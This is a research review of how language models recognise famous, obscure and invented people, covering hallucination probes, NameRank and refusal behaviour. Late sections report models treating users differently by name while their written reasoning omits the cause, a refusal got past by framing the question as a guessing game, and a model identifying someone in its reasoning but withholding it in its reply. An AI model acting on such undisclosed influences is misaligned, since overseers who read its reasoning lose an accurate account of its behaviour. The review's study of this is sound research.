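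The best score, 0.93, comes from a comparison with only nine athletes in the false group. Each athlete appears in a ninth of the pairs, so one athlete can move the AUROC by up to 0.11. If the labels were random, the AUROC for one fixed measure would have a standard deviation of about 0.11, compared with 0.063 for 42 famous and 42 invented names. Choosing the best of about 50 layers raises the scores further, and one shuffle per comparison is too few to show how high scores can get by chance.

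Brzezinka treats the 0.93 as a hint of a weak correctness signal and considers the overall result mostly negative. That is fair, but the data don't rule out a stronger signal. With 200 athletes in each group, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.03, and a moderate signal would be easy to detect.

### Agreement among sampled answers

To calculate semantic entropy, the measure of disagreement among sampled answers, Brzezinka used Claude Sonnet 5 to sort each athlete's five answers into groups with the same meaning. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

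$$-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if all five answers have the same meaning, 0.95 if three agree and the other two differ from them and from each other, and 1.61 if all five differ. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the answers are true, because a model that invents the same championship five times also gets 0.

The average for famous athletes fell from 0.91 in the smallest model to 0.26 in the largest, but for invented athletes it fell only from 1.42 to 0.97. Larger models therefore give much more consistent answers about famous people, including on details that are false.

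Brzezinka reports that semantic entropy predicts false answers with an AUROC of 0.78, 0.83 and 0.87 in the three larger models, and concludes that it succeeds where the concentration measures fail. But these scores cover all 126 athletes, while the concentration measures were tested on separating correct from false answers among the 42 famous ones. The larger set is easier because its other 84 athletes are obscure or invented, and the models presumably answered incorrectly about all of them.

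A little arithmetic shows how much easier it is. Suppose a detector can tell perfectly whether an athlete is famous but knows nothing else. If a share $u$ of the false answers concerns people who aren't famous, and all the correct answers concern people who are, the detector ranks that share correctly and guesses on the rest:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = u + \frac{1-u}{2} = \frac{1+u}{2}$$

In the largest model, 19 athletes count as correct and 107 as false, and 84 of those 107 are obscure or invented. That makes $u$ about 0.79 and the AUROC 0.89.

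| Model | Semantic entropy | Fame alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5B | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 7B | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 11B | 0.87 | 0.89 |

An athlete's fame alone would therefore predict false answers slightly better than semantic entropy did. Semantic entropy may still help predict false answers about famous athletes, but Brzezinka gives no separate score for them.

### False answers that depend on the person

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, published in October 2025, offers an explanation for why correct and false answers about famous people are hard to separate. A model may produce both in the same way. It has learned that Barack Obama is strongly associated with Chicago, so it may answer "Chicago" when the question is where he was born. The same association gives the right answer to a question about where he taught law. (The study's own example has him studying in Chicago, which he didn't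 do, so people can make this kind of mistake too.)

The study used 12,293 questions about people, covering their father, mother, spouse and date of birth. It sorted the answers from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B into three classes:

- Factual associations are correct answers.
- Associated hallucinations are false answers that depend strongly on the person named.
- Unassociated hallucinations are false answers that depend on the name only weakly. If a model has learned nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston, it may give "Portland" as her birthplace simply because the sentence calls for a city.

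To sort the false answers, the team blocked attention to the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of the possible next tokens before and after blocking, and $M$ is their average, the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t P_t \log\frac{P_t}{M_t} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t Q_t \log\frac{Q_t}{M_t}$$

Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 80% and "Honolulu" 20%, and blocking the name swaps the two probabilities. The divergence is then about 0.19; it would be 0 if blocking had no effect. A false answer counts as associated if its divergence is above the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

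The cut-off is rather high. If a false answer depends on the name even slightly less than the average correct answer does, it counts as unassociated, though it may also draw on something the model has learned about the person. The second class therefore contains only the most name-dependent errors, and the third contains more than just blind guesses.

The team then grouped the people into three bins by monthly Wikipedia page views. The table shows Llama's results for the lowest and highest bins.

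| Answer | Least viewed | Most viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucination | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 94% | 34% |

For little-known people, nearly every error is unassociated, which suggests that a name's spelling alone seldom makes an answer count as associated. For example, a Polish surname makes a Polish name more likely for the father, but only 1% of the answers in this bin passed the cut-off for association.

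Associated hallucinations are much more common for popular people. The study warns that they could make up a substantial part of the errors users meet, because people often ask about well-known subjects. In its own data, however, only 14 of every 48 errors about the most-viewed people (29%) are associated.

### Internal similarities between correct and false answers

Associated hallucinations resemble correct answers inside the model. When the team disturbed the activations at the name or at the end of the prompt, the same layers mattered for both kinds of answer. Attention was also similar, but the study acknowledges that this is partly because the team used attention to define the classes. The two interventions on activations are more independent evidence.

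In the early layers, the vectors at the end of the prompt are nearly the same for every question of a given class, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). By layer 25 of 32, the similarity has fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations. Information about a familiar person seems to move each vector in its own direction, while the vector for an unfamiliar name remains closer to what the question alone would produce.

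The study concludes that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling learned information, not whether its answer is true. Its detection tests support this. The table shows how well several signals separated each kind of false answer from correct answers in Llama.

| Signal | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
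| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Page views alone detect unassociated hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.87, not far below the best probe. A probe could therefore get most of its score by distinguishing popular people from obscure ones. Agreement among answers has the same weakness, which is another reason to doubt that Brzezinka's semantic entropy scores reflect much beyond recognition.

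The probe's score of 0.69 for associated hallucinations may reflect some information about correctness. Its confidence interval (0.66 to 0.72) excludes guessing, and popularity can't explain the score because page views are useless in this comparison. But the probe can also detect which question the prompt asks. If Llama is right about spouses more often than about mothers, for example, a probe could beat guessing by giving every question about a spouse a higher score. A comparison within each type of question would rule this out.

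The overlap also limits what training can achieve. After the team fine-tuned Llama to decline questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those that had led to associated hallucinations. It declined questions it had previously answered correctly about as often (29.5%).

### Signals that predict a correct answer

Several other studies report that whether a model's answer is correct can be partly predicted from its activations. Each used a mix of familiar and unfamiliar subjects or a different kind of task, so recognition may account for some of the results.

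Ferrando and colleagues searched for SAE latents that respond differently before correct and incorrect answers. They excluded questions that the model declined and measured activations at the last formatting token before the answer. For each latent, they calculated a t-statistic by dividing the difference between its average activations in the two groups by the standard error of that difference. They then ranked the latents by their weakest result across entity types, as they had with the known and unknown latents.

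The best latent in the chat version of Gemma 2B, a predecessor of the Gemma 2 models, had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it activates on statements that something is undisclosed or undecided, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation, so Ferrando and colleagues interpret it as a sign of uncertainty.

Recognition alone could produce a score this high. The unknown label depends on wrong answers, so errors are bound to be more common for unknown entities. By the formula above, a latent that only detected unknown entities would score 0.73 if 46% of the errors concerned them and all the correct answers concerned known ones. Ferrando and colleagues plot errors for known and unknown entities separately but don't calculate an AUROC for known entities alone. The test also covered only films, cities and songs, not people, because Gemma declined to answer nearly every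 question about basketball players.

In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) tried to predict whether a model would recall each fact, instead of making one prediction per entity. They asked about football players, films, cities and songs, and read the activations at the end of the prompt. This design is better for separating recognition from factual knowledge, because for 1,865 of the 3,669 entities, Gemma 2 2B could recall at least one fact and failed on at least one other.

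Linear probes predicted whether a fact was labelled known or forgotten with an AUROC of about 0.90 in both Gemma 2 models. A fact was labelled known if more of the correct answer's tokens ranked among the model's top 500 predictions, out of a vocabulary of about 256,000, than in the bottom 30% of that vocabulary. It was labelled forgotten if the reverse was true. These labels don't measure whether the model answers correctly. When asked who directed *Inception*, a model could rank "Christopher" 400th and answer with somebody else's name, and the fact could still be labelled known.

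The forgotten label is also odd, because even a model that had never encountered a film should rank a common first name above most of its vocabulary, which includes punctuation and fragments of foreign words. If the right answer ranks in the bottom 30%, that may be because the researchers split it into tokens that don't match how the model would begin it.

The type of question could also affect the label. When the answer is a year, all ten digits probably rank among the model's top 500 tokens, so the fact would count as known even if the model hasn't learned it. A probe that detected only the type of question could then score well without detecting recognition or correctness.

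Models know some facts but not others about many people, and a probe that detects only familiarity can't distinguish the two. Suppose a model gets three of four facts right about a famous footballer and one of four about an obscure one. The probe would give the famous player 0.9 on every question and the obscure player 0.2.

| Pairs of a correct and a false answer | Number | Points for the probe |
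|---|---|---|
| Both about the famous player | 3 | 1.5 |
| Correct about the famous player, false about the obscure one | 9 | 9 |
| Correct about the obscure player, false about the famous one | 1 | 0 |
| Both about the obscure player | 3 | 1.5 |

Ties count as half a point, so the probe gets 12 points out of 16, an AUROC of 0.75. But if every comparison is between two facts about the same player, its AUROC is 0.5. The study's main text includes no such test, and it doesn't mention keeping all the facts about an entity together when dividing the data into training and test sets. If the same player appears in both sets, a probe can learn how often the model gets facts about that player right.

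One robustness test fits the familiarity explanation. The probe's accuracy on Gemma 2 2B fell from 82% to 65% when the prompt began with other true facts about the same entity, but only to 75% when the added facts were about other entities. Facts about the same entity may have made the name look familiar whether or not the model could recall the fact being tested. Tamoyan and colleagues suggest instead that the extra text dilutes the signal, which is also possible.

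In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. Brzezinka considers this the closest earlier work to the Bielik probes. Because such a probe runs before the model answers, it can't detect a mistake in the answer's wording, but it can detect that the subject is unfamiliar. This could account for much of its success on questions about people.

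### Errors that recognition cannot explain

Questions that don't depend on recognising a name are the best place to look for a separate correctness signal. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice exam questions in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* They measured a model's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probability over the four options, then sorted the questions by whether the model was confident and whether it was right.

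In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found 255 SAE features that didn't respond to uncertainty but were more active when the model was confident and wrong than when it was confident and right. Another 102 responded to both error and uncertainty. Three of these 102 were enough to predict whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of about 0.79. Using these three to decide which questions the model should answer raised its accuracy on the questions it answered from 62% to 81%, but it answered only 53% of them all. It therefore correctly answered about 43% of all the questions instead of 62%.

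Few of these questions depend on whether the model knows a particular person, so name recognition is an unlikely explanation. The features could still reflect how difficult a question is or how familiar its subject is. The model also seems to make little use of the 255 features linked only to errors. Patel and colleagues switched off 137 of them one at a time, and accuracy hardly changed for 68% of those tested. In contrast, switching off a single feature linked only to uncertainty lowered accuracy by as much as 10 percentage points. They caution that the error features might matter in other tasks.

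Recognition alone can help detect errors in long answers. Brzezinka describes Obeso and colleagues' *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, whose probes flag made-up names, as an extension of the familiarity signal that Ferrando and colleagues found. If a model invents a paper's title, the title is unfamiliar because no such paper exists, so a detector can flag it without using any facts about the supposed author.

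A detector that relied only on familiarity would miss errors in which the model connects a real name to the wrong person. When Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper by other researchers, both he and the paper were well known. Lewandowski's invented world championship is the same kind of error, since the competition exists and he is a footballer. Researchers would have to score a detector separately on made-up names and on real names that the model has attached to the wrong person to find out whether it responds to more than familiarity.

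## What models say when asked about famous, obscure and invented people

Outside researchers have to judge whether closed models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 recognize a name from what the models write. Li and Shi did this in July 2026 with a score called NameRank. They asked 36 models one question about each of 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities.

### How NameRank works

A reply earns credit only for a specific, correct fact that nobody could guess or take from the question. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, has a reference profile of each entity. It can reject a claim on the strength of anything it knows, but it can credit one only if it can verify it. If $r_{e,m}$ is 1 when model $m$ earns credit for entity $e$ and 0 when it doesn't, the entity's score is the average over the models:

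$$\mathrm{NameRank}(e) = \frac{1}{36}\sum_{m=1}^{36} r_{e,m}$$

Jiayi Weng, an OpenAI engineer who created the software library Tianshou, scores 0.22 because 8 of the 36 models replied with a fact that earned credit. One more such reply would have raised the score to 0.25. The score does not show whether the other 28 models replied "unknown", kept to generalities or described somebody else. Tianshou itself scores 0.78, with 28 of the 36 models earning credit.

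To test whether guessing could produce a score like 0.22, Li and Shi made up 45 entities, gave them the same kinds of descriptions and profiles, and put them through the same procedure. No model can have learned about these entities, so any credit must come from a lucky guess or a mistake by the judge. Invented people scored 0.02 or less. For six invented medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the score rounds to 0.00, so at most one of 216 replies earned credit. Invented papers scored 0.06, since models can guess the topic from a descriptive title.

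This floor may be slightly too low for real people. A guess about a university or an employer has more chances to be right for a real medallist, who has a whole career, than for an invented one, who has only the few facts in a made-up profile. The rule against guessable facts should exclude most of these guesses.

### From laureates to medallists

The table shows average scores for some groups of people, and roughly how many of the 36 models recognised a typical member.

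| Group | Score | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureates in physics, 2000–2023 | 0.98 | 35 |
| Turing Award winners | 0.97 | 35 |
| Originators of named AI methods | 0.65 | 23 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 | 20 |
| Researchers with 500 to 30,000 citations | 0.40 | 14 |
| IMO gold medallists | 0.12 | 4 |
| Authors listed on the DeepSeek-V3 report | 0.10 | 4 |
| Authors listed on OpenAI's GPT-5 system card | 0.09 | 3 |
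| Gold medallists of China's mathematical olympiad | 0.03 | 1 |

Scores vary within groups. Among the 20 gold medallists of China's 2009 informatics olympiad, the median score was 0.056, equivalent to two models, but one who became a professor at Stanford scored 0.39. Li, who won a bronze medal in the same contest, scored 0.22.

Like players who appear only in team sheets, the GPT-5 system card's authors are named in a long list that gives no facts about them individually, and few models can state any. But NameRank gives no credit for only recognizing a name, so the models' activations might still distinguish these names from invented ones.

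Li and Shi argue that models recognise people through the distinctively named things those people made, and that a medal alone adds almost nothing. In 7 of 10 pairs, a tool or company scored higher than the person behind it. Readers of a forum post by Ye, a software developer who tried NameRank on himself, raised a good objection to this comparison. They pointed out that anyone who starts from well-known projects should expect the makers to be less well known on average, just as someone who starts from famous actors would find many of their films obscure.

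Citations predict the scores poorly. Among 603 researchers, the number of citations explains about 22% of the variation in scores (a correlation of about 0.47). The h-index, which combines the number of a researcher's papers with how often others cite them, explains no more, and the two measures together explain 28%. The relationship is weak partly because the sample leaves out both uncited researchers and the most cited ones, and a narrow range weakens any correlation.

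Wikipedia page views correlate strongly with the scores in some professions and barely at all in others. The correlation was 0.86 among athletes and 0.83 among actors, but 0.11 among computer science faculty and 0.05 among less prominent researchers. Li and Shi also found no matching article for 66% of their entities. A list of famous and obscure researchers based on page views would therefore be much less reliable than a similar list of athletes.

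The scores also depend on the judge. When Li and Shi had three models grade the same 538 replies, Gemini gave credit to 57%, Claude Opus 4.6 to 58% and GPT-5.1 to 42%. With GPT-5.1 as judge, the IMO medallists' average score fell from 0.12 to 0.03 and the computer science faculty's from 0.58 to 0.28. All three judges ranked the groups in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than a statement such as "one model in eight recognises an IMO medallist". The wording of the question mattered less, with the medallists' average ranging from 0.12 to 0.18 across four versions.

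The paper needs careful reading because a coding agent planned and ran the experiments and wrote the text under the two researchers' direction. Some of its claims don't match its tables. For example, according to the text, mentioning a person's creation in the question raised the scores of only two of the 11 creators, but the table lists four increases.

### Asking a model which person it knows better

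Li and Shi asked models to compare names instead of using the simpler test of asking whether they know somebody. This avoided the problem that some models, such as Gemma 2, tend to answer yes for any name. If a model leans towards "yes" equally for every name, the bias cancels out when it has to choose between two of them.

Li and Shi used 400 real entities and 30 invented ones, arranged in 3,350 pairs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had to choose the entity it knew more specific facts about, or answer that it knew both equally well or neither. They repeated a tenth of the pairs in reverse order, and the models gave consistent answers in 85 to 90% of cases.

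To turn the choices into a ranking, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity a strength $s$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

If two people's strengths differ by 1.1, a model should choose the stronger one about 75% of the time. Li and Shi used a version that allows ties.

Each model's ranking had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.61 with the NameRank scores. The paper's main text gives 0.83 for the three rankings combined, but this is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The three rankings correlate with one another at about 0.90, so averaging them adds little new information. With an average correlation of 0.57 with NameRank, the combination should reach only about

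$$\frac{3 \times 0.57}{\sqrt{3 + 6 \times 0.90}} \approx 0.59$$

The 0.83 may come from a different version of the scores.

Li and Shi conclude that a model's self-report reflects how famous an entity is in general, not what the model itself knows. Their main evidence is that each model's ranking was almost unrelated to its own earlier performance on entities it knew (correlations of −0.09 to 0.04). But they measured performance by how much of the reference profile a reply covered. They reject this measure for NameRank because a model scores lower if it knows different facts from those in the profile. They also concede in an appendix that the measure can't rank a model's depth of knowledge, so the near-zero correlations are weak evidence about self-knowledge.

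The other results are more favourable to self-report:

| Model | Chose the entity it knew | Chose the one it didn't know | Preferred an invented entity to a known one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 12% | 1 of 232 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 14% | 0 of 241 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 9% | 0 of 211 |

In most of the remaining cases in the first two columns, the model answered "neither". In a few pairs (14 to 69 per model), the entity the model didn't know was the more famous one. If the models only reported fame, they should have chosen that entity, but they did so in at most 9% of these pairs. GPT-5.5 usually chose the entity it knew, and all three models answered "neither" more often than usual. The percentages are rough because there were so few pairs. Self-report in this format seems to distinguish known people from invented ones well, but it ranks real people only roughly.

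### When models decline to answer

A model is more likely to admit ignorance if the question invites it to. The NameRank prompt explicitly invites models to reply "unknown". Li and Shi count 84,518 replies that showed recognition and 43,831 that attempted an answer without earning credit. If these figures cover all 168,660 replies, the remaining 40,000 or so were refusals, which means that models that showed no recognition attempted an answer slightly more often than they declined. Some models never declined.

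Brzezinka's question about Polish athletes contained no such invitation and required a one-sentence answer. The Bielik models' 2,520 answers included only two refusals and one hedge. The largest model gave both refusals, one about an obscure athlete and the other about an invented one, and the 7B model gave the hedge. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified the answers. An earlier search for six stock phrases had missed both refusals and matched only a song title.

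The same prompts had a very different effect on the larger Gemma 4 model. The table shows how many of the 42 athletes in each group the model declined to describe in all five attempts.

| Model | Famous | Obscure | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 7 | 28 | 24 |

Brzezinka counted refusals in Gemma by searching for stock phrases and in Bielik by having a language model read every answer, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. The Gemma counts are also low because they include only athletes for whom the model refused all five times. A model that declined 90% of the time would decline all five times for only 59% of athletes, and the smaller model's zeros don't mean that it never declined. But the 59 athletes in the second row account for at least 295 refusals in 630 answers, against 2 in 630 for the largest Bielik model, and no plausible difference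 in counting could explain a gap that large.

Weaker recognition can't explain it either, because probes separated famous from obscure athletes almost perfectly in Bielik. Probes did equally well on average in both sizes of Gemma 4, but only the 12B model declined consistently. How well a model's activations separate known from unknown people therefore doesn't determine how often it declines.

Brzezinka attributes the difference to how developers tuned the models. This is plausible, since the 11B Bielik and 12B Gemma models are similar in size and received identical prompts. It also fits the steering experiments on Gemma 2, where changing a chat model's activations could push it towards refusal. But to isolate the effect of tuning, a researcher would have to train two copies of the same base model, one to decline and one to answer.

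Gemma declined at least as often for obscure athletes as for invented ones, so a refusal also doesn't indicate that a person is invented. An answer doesn't indicate that the model knows the person, either. Of the 42 famous athletes, it declined all five times for 7 and was fully correct all five times for another 7. For the other 28, it answered at least once but didn't give five fully correct answers.

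### Private individuals and what their names reveal

Most people are less well known than a lower-league athlete, but a model can still describe some of them correctly. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) had 303 EU residents test GPT-4o on their own names. Each participant chose three of 50 personal features, entered the true answers and checked the model's guesses. Participants judged 45% of its top guesses correct.

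GPT-4o did best on features that are easy to guess, so that result may overstate how much it knew about ordinary people. The last column gives possible ways a model could be right without recognising the person.

| Feature | Correct | Participant had seen it online | Possible source of a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94% | 87% | First name |
| Sexual orientation | 84% | 44% | Most common answer |
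| Native language | 77% | 66% | Country suggested by the name |
| Eye colour | 72% | 33% | Region suggested by the name, and few options |
| Citizenship | 62% | 62% | Country suggested by the name |
| Place of birth | 38% | 33% | Large city in that country |
| Occupation | 7% | 83% | Little to go on |
| Date of birth | 4% | 49% | Little to go on |
| Height | 0% | 19% | Little to go on |

GPT-4o was also right for seven of the eight participants who asked how many people they had killed.

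Occupation is the most informative row. Of the 30 participants who chose it, 25 had seen their occupation online, but the model got only two right. A model that had learned about these people should have done much better, because a job is among the first things a profile mentions. Accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% for those who didn't. It was 46% for participants with rare names and 50% for those with common names, although a rare name should help a model that recognises people, because fewer people share it.

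Staufer and Morehouse tested whether GPT-4o was just giving the most common answer. A model that always guessed brown eyes would be wrong about everyone with blue eyes, but GPT-4o's accuracy stayed fairly high for less common traits. This rules out a constant guess, but GPT-4o could still have been guessing from the name, such as blue eyes for a Swedish name and brown for a Greek one. Staufer and Morehouse acknowledge that they can't exclude this.

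The method may also have helped the model guess correctly. For each feature, GPT-4o completed sentences such as "[Name]'s eye colour is", followed by two letters. Some pairs of letters came from the participant's true answer and 20 others were random. The random pairs always contained a vowel, so "bl" could appear only if the participant's answer began that way. Staufer and Morehouse partly corrected for this by comparing the results with those for "this person" instead of the name. But the name and the letters together can reveal more than either does alone. For example, a Polish name followed by "Wa" strongly suggests Warsaw as a place of birth.

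A better control would pair each participant with an invented person who has the same first name and an equally typical surname from the same country, and use the same letters for both. Only the model's extra accuracy on the real person would then count as evidence of recognition. NameRank would not count most of the correct guesses in this study, because its judge excludes facts that a name can suggest, such as nationality.

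The study also tested eight models on 100 famous people and 100 invented names. Most of the models gave more consistent completions for the famous people, but consistency didn't guarantee accuracy. Many models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" as the completion for sentences about which hand a person uses.

### Behaviour that changes with the user's name

Recognition can affect a model's behaviour even when nobody asks about the person. In a 2026 study, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told Claude who its user was and gave it tasks unrelated to the user's identity. The setup is realistic because the programming tool Claude Code includes the user's email address in the text the model reads.

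The researchers made four groups of 70 identities:

- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers;
- invented colleagues with the same employers but names from the general population;
- famous people outside AI, such as the sprinter Usain Bolt;
- ordinary Americans, who served as the baseline.

Comparing a famous Anthropic employee with invented colleagues separates the effect of the name from the effect of the employer. If Claude treated everyone at Anthropic alike, the famous employee and the invented ones would get the same results.

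When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the names and professions of the famous users and asked what it knew about them, it recalled specific achievements for 61 to 71% of them. It often hedged. For the racing driver Nico Rosberg, for example, it wrote "if you happen to be the Nico Rosberg". In the other tasks, Claude models had to predict how they would act in a dilemma, estimate whether they could solve a hard problem, grade an answer or respond to a borderline harmful request.

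With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The invented colleagues shifted the results in the same direction but by less. The employer therefore seems to explain part of the effect, and name recognition is the most likely explanation for the rest.

The effects were small on average but much larger for a few people. For Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. The team then compared her with two invented Anthropic employees and two ordinary users on 24 models from several developers. Confidence was lower for her than for the ordinary users in 22 models, and the difference was statistically significant in 16.

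Such a shift is evidence that a model distinguishes the name from others, but its size doesn't measure how well the model knows the person. The shift seems to depend on what the model has learned about someone as well as how much. Claude was less suspicious of borderline requests from Askell than from an ordinary user, and more suspicious of those from Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising the AI industry. The absence of a shift doesn't show that a name is unfamiliar, because a model could know an actor's whole career and still grade answers for him as it would for anyone else.

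Claude's written reasoning mentioned the user in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%), according to a second model that saw only summaries of the reasoning. In the comparison of 24 models, GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning texts and the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, but the shifts in behaviour remained. A researcher who checked only the written reasoning would therefore miss recognition in many newer models.

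### Personal reports

In 2026, several people with modest online followings reported that Claude Fable 5 could describe them or their work without searching the web. Some of the details were impressive, such as the exact titles of two dozen blog posts. But people are more likely to post when a model recognizes them than when it doesn't, and they rarely try invented names for comparison. Some of the descriptions also included guesses based on the name or the user's location. These anecdotes are useful for deciding what to test, but not for estimating how many people a model knows.

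Users' experiences suggest that a model may know who someone is even when it refuses to say. Some users got an answer only after they presented the question as a guessing game, and others noticed that the model identified them in its reasoning but declined to in its reply.

Ye tested more systematically, asking 37 models about himself. Fourteen recognised him, and 31 recognised FSRS, a flashcard scheduling method he created. When he added "the creator of FSRS" to the question, 28 models passed. In Li and Shi's test of 11 creators, the same kind of hint made no difference on average.

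His result has two possible explanations. The hint may have helped the models retrieve facts about Ye that his name alone did not bring up, or it may have let them describe FSRS in detail and get credit for knowing its creator. Counting only facts about Ye that are unrelated to FSRS would show which explanation is right.

### What answers can and cannot establish

Models' answers and activations agree best for famous and invented names. Nearly every model in NameRank can state a specific fact about a Nobel laureate and almost none can do so for an invented researcher, and probes separate famous from invented names almost without error. Obscure people are hard to tell from invented ones by either method. Most Chinese olympiad medallists score close to the floor, and the Bielik probes were less accurate at separating obscure athletes from invented ones than at separating either group from famous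 ones.

Bielik shows the clearest disagreement between a model's activations and its answers. Its activations indicate that a name is unfamiliar, but it writes a biography anyway. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a chat model declines to answer whenever an internal familiarity score is below a threshold. Famous people score about 0.9 and invented ones about 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the model declines for all the invented people and none of the famous ones. With a threshold of 0.1, it never declines. The AUROC of the familiarity score is 1.0 in both cases, so the refusals indicate where the threshold is but not how well the model distinguishes the two groups.

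Real models are more complicated, since in Claude 3.5 Haiku familiarity seems to switch off a refusal that is otherwise the default. But the same difficulty remains, because each kind of reply is compatible with several internal states:

| Reply | What may have happened inside the model |
|---|---|
| A specific, correct fact | It learned the fact, or it made a lucky guess |
| A correct but generic description | It recognised the person, or it inferred the description from the name or the question |
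| A false biography | It had no information and didn't decline, or it recognised the person and got the facts wrong |
| "Unknown" | It had no information, found the name familiar but recalled no facts, or withheld what it had learned |

NameRank accounts for the case in the first row by measuring how often guesses earn credit. It can't distinguish between the possibilities in the last row, because they all score zero. A low score therefore shows that models don't produce facts about a person when asked in this way, but they may still recognise the name.

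With an open model, researchers could check whether it recognizes some of the people for whom it replies "unknown". They would put NameRank's question to the model, apply a familiarity probe to the same prompts, and look for people who get both that reply and a high familiarity score. Only the developer can run this comparison on a closed model.
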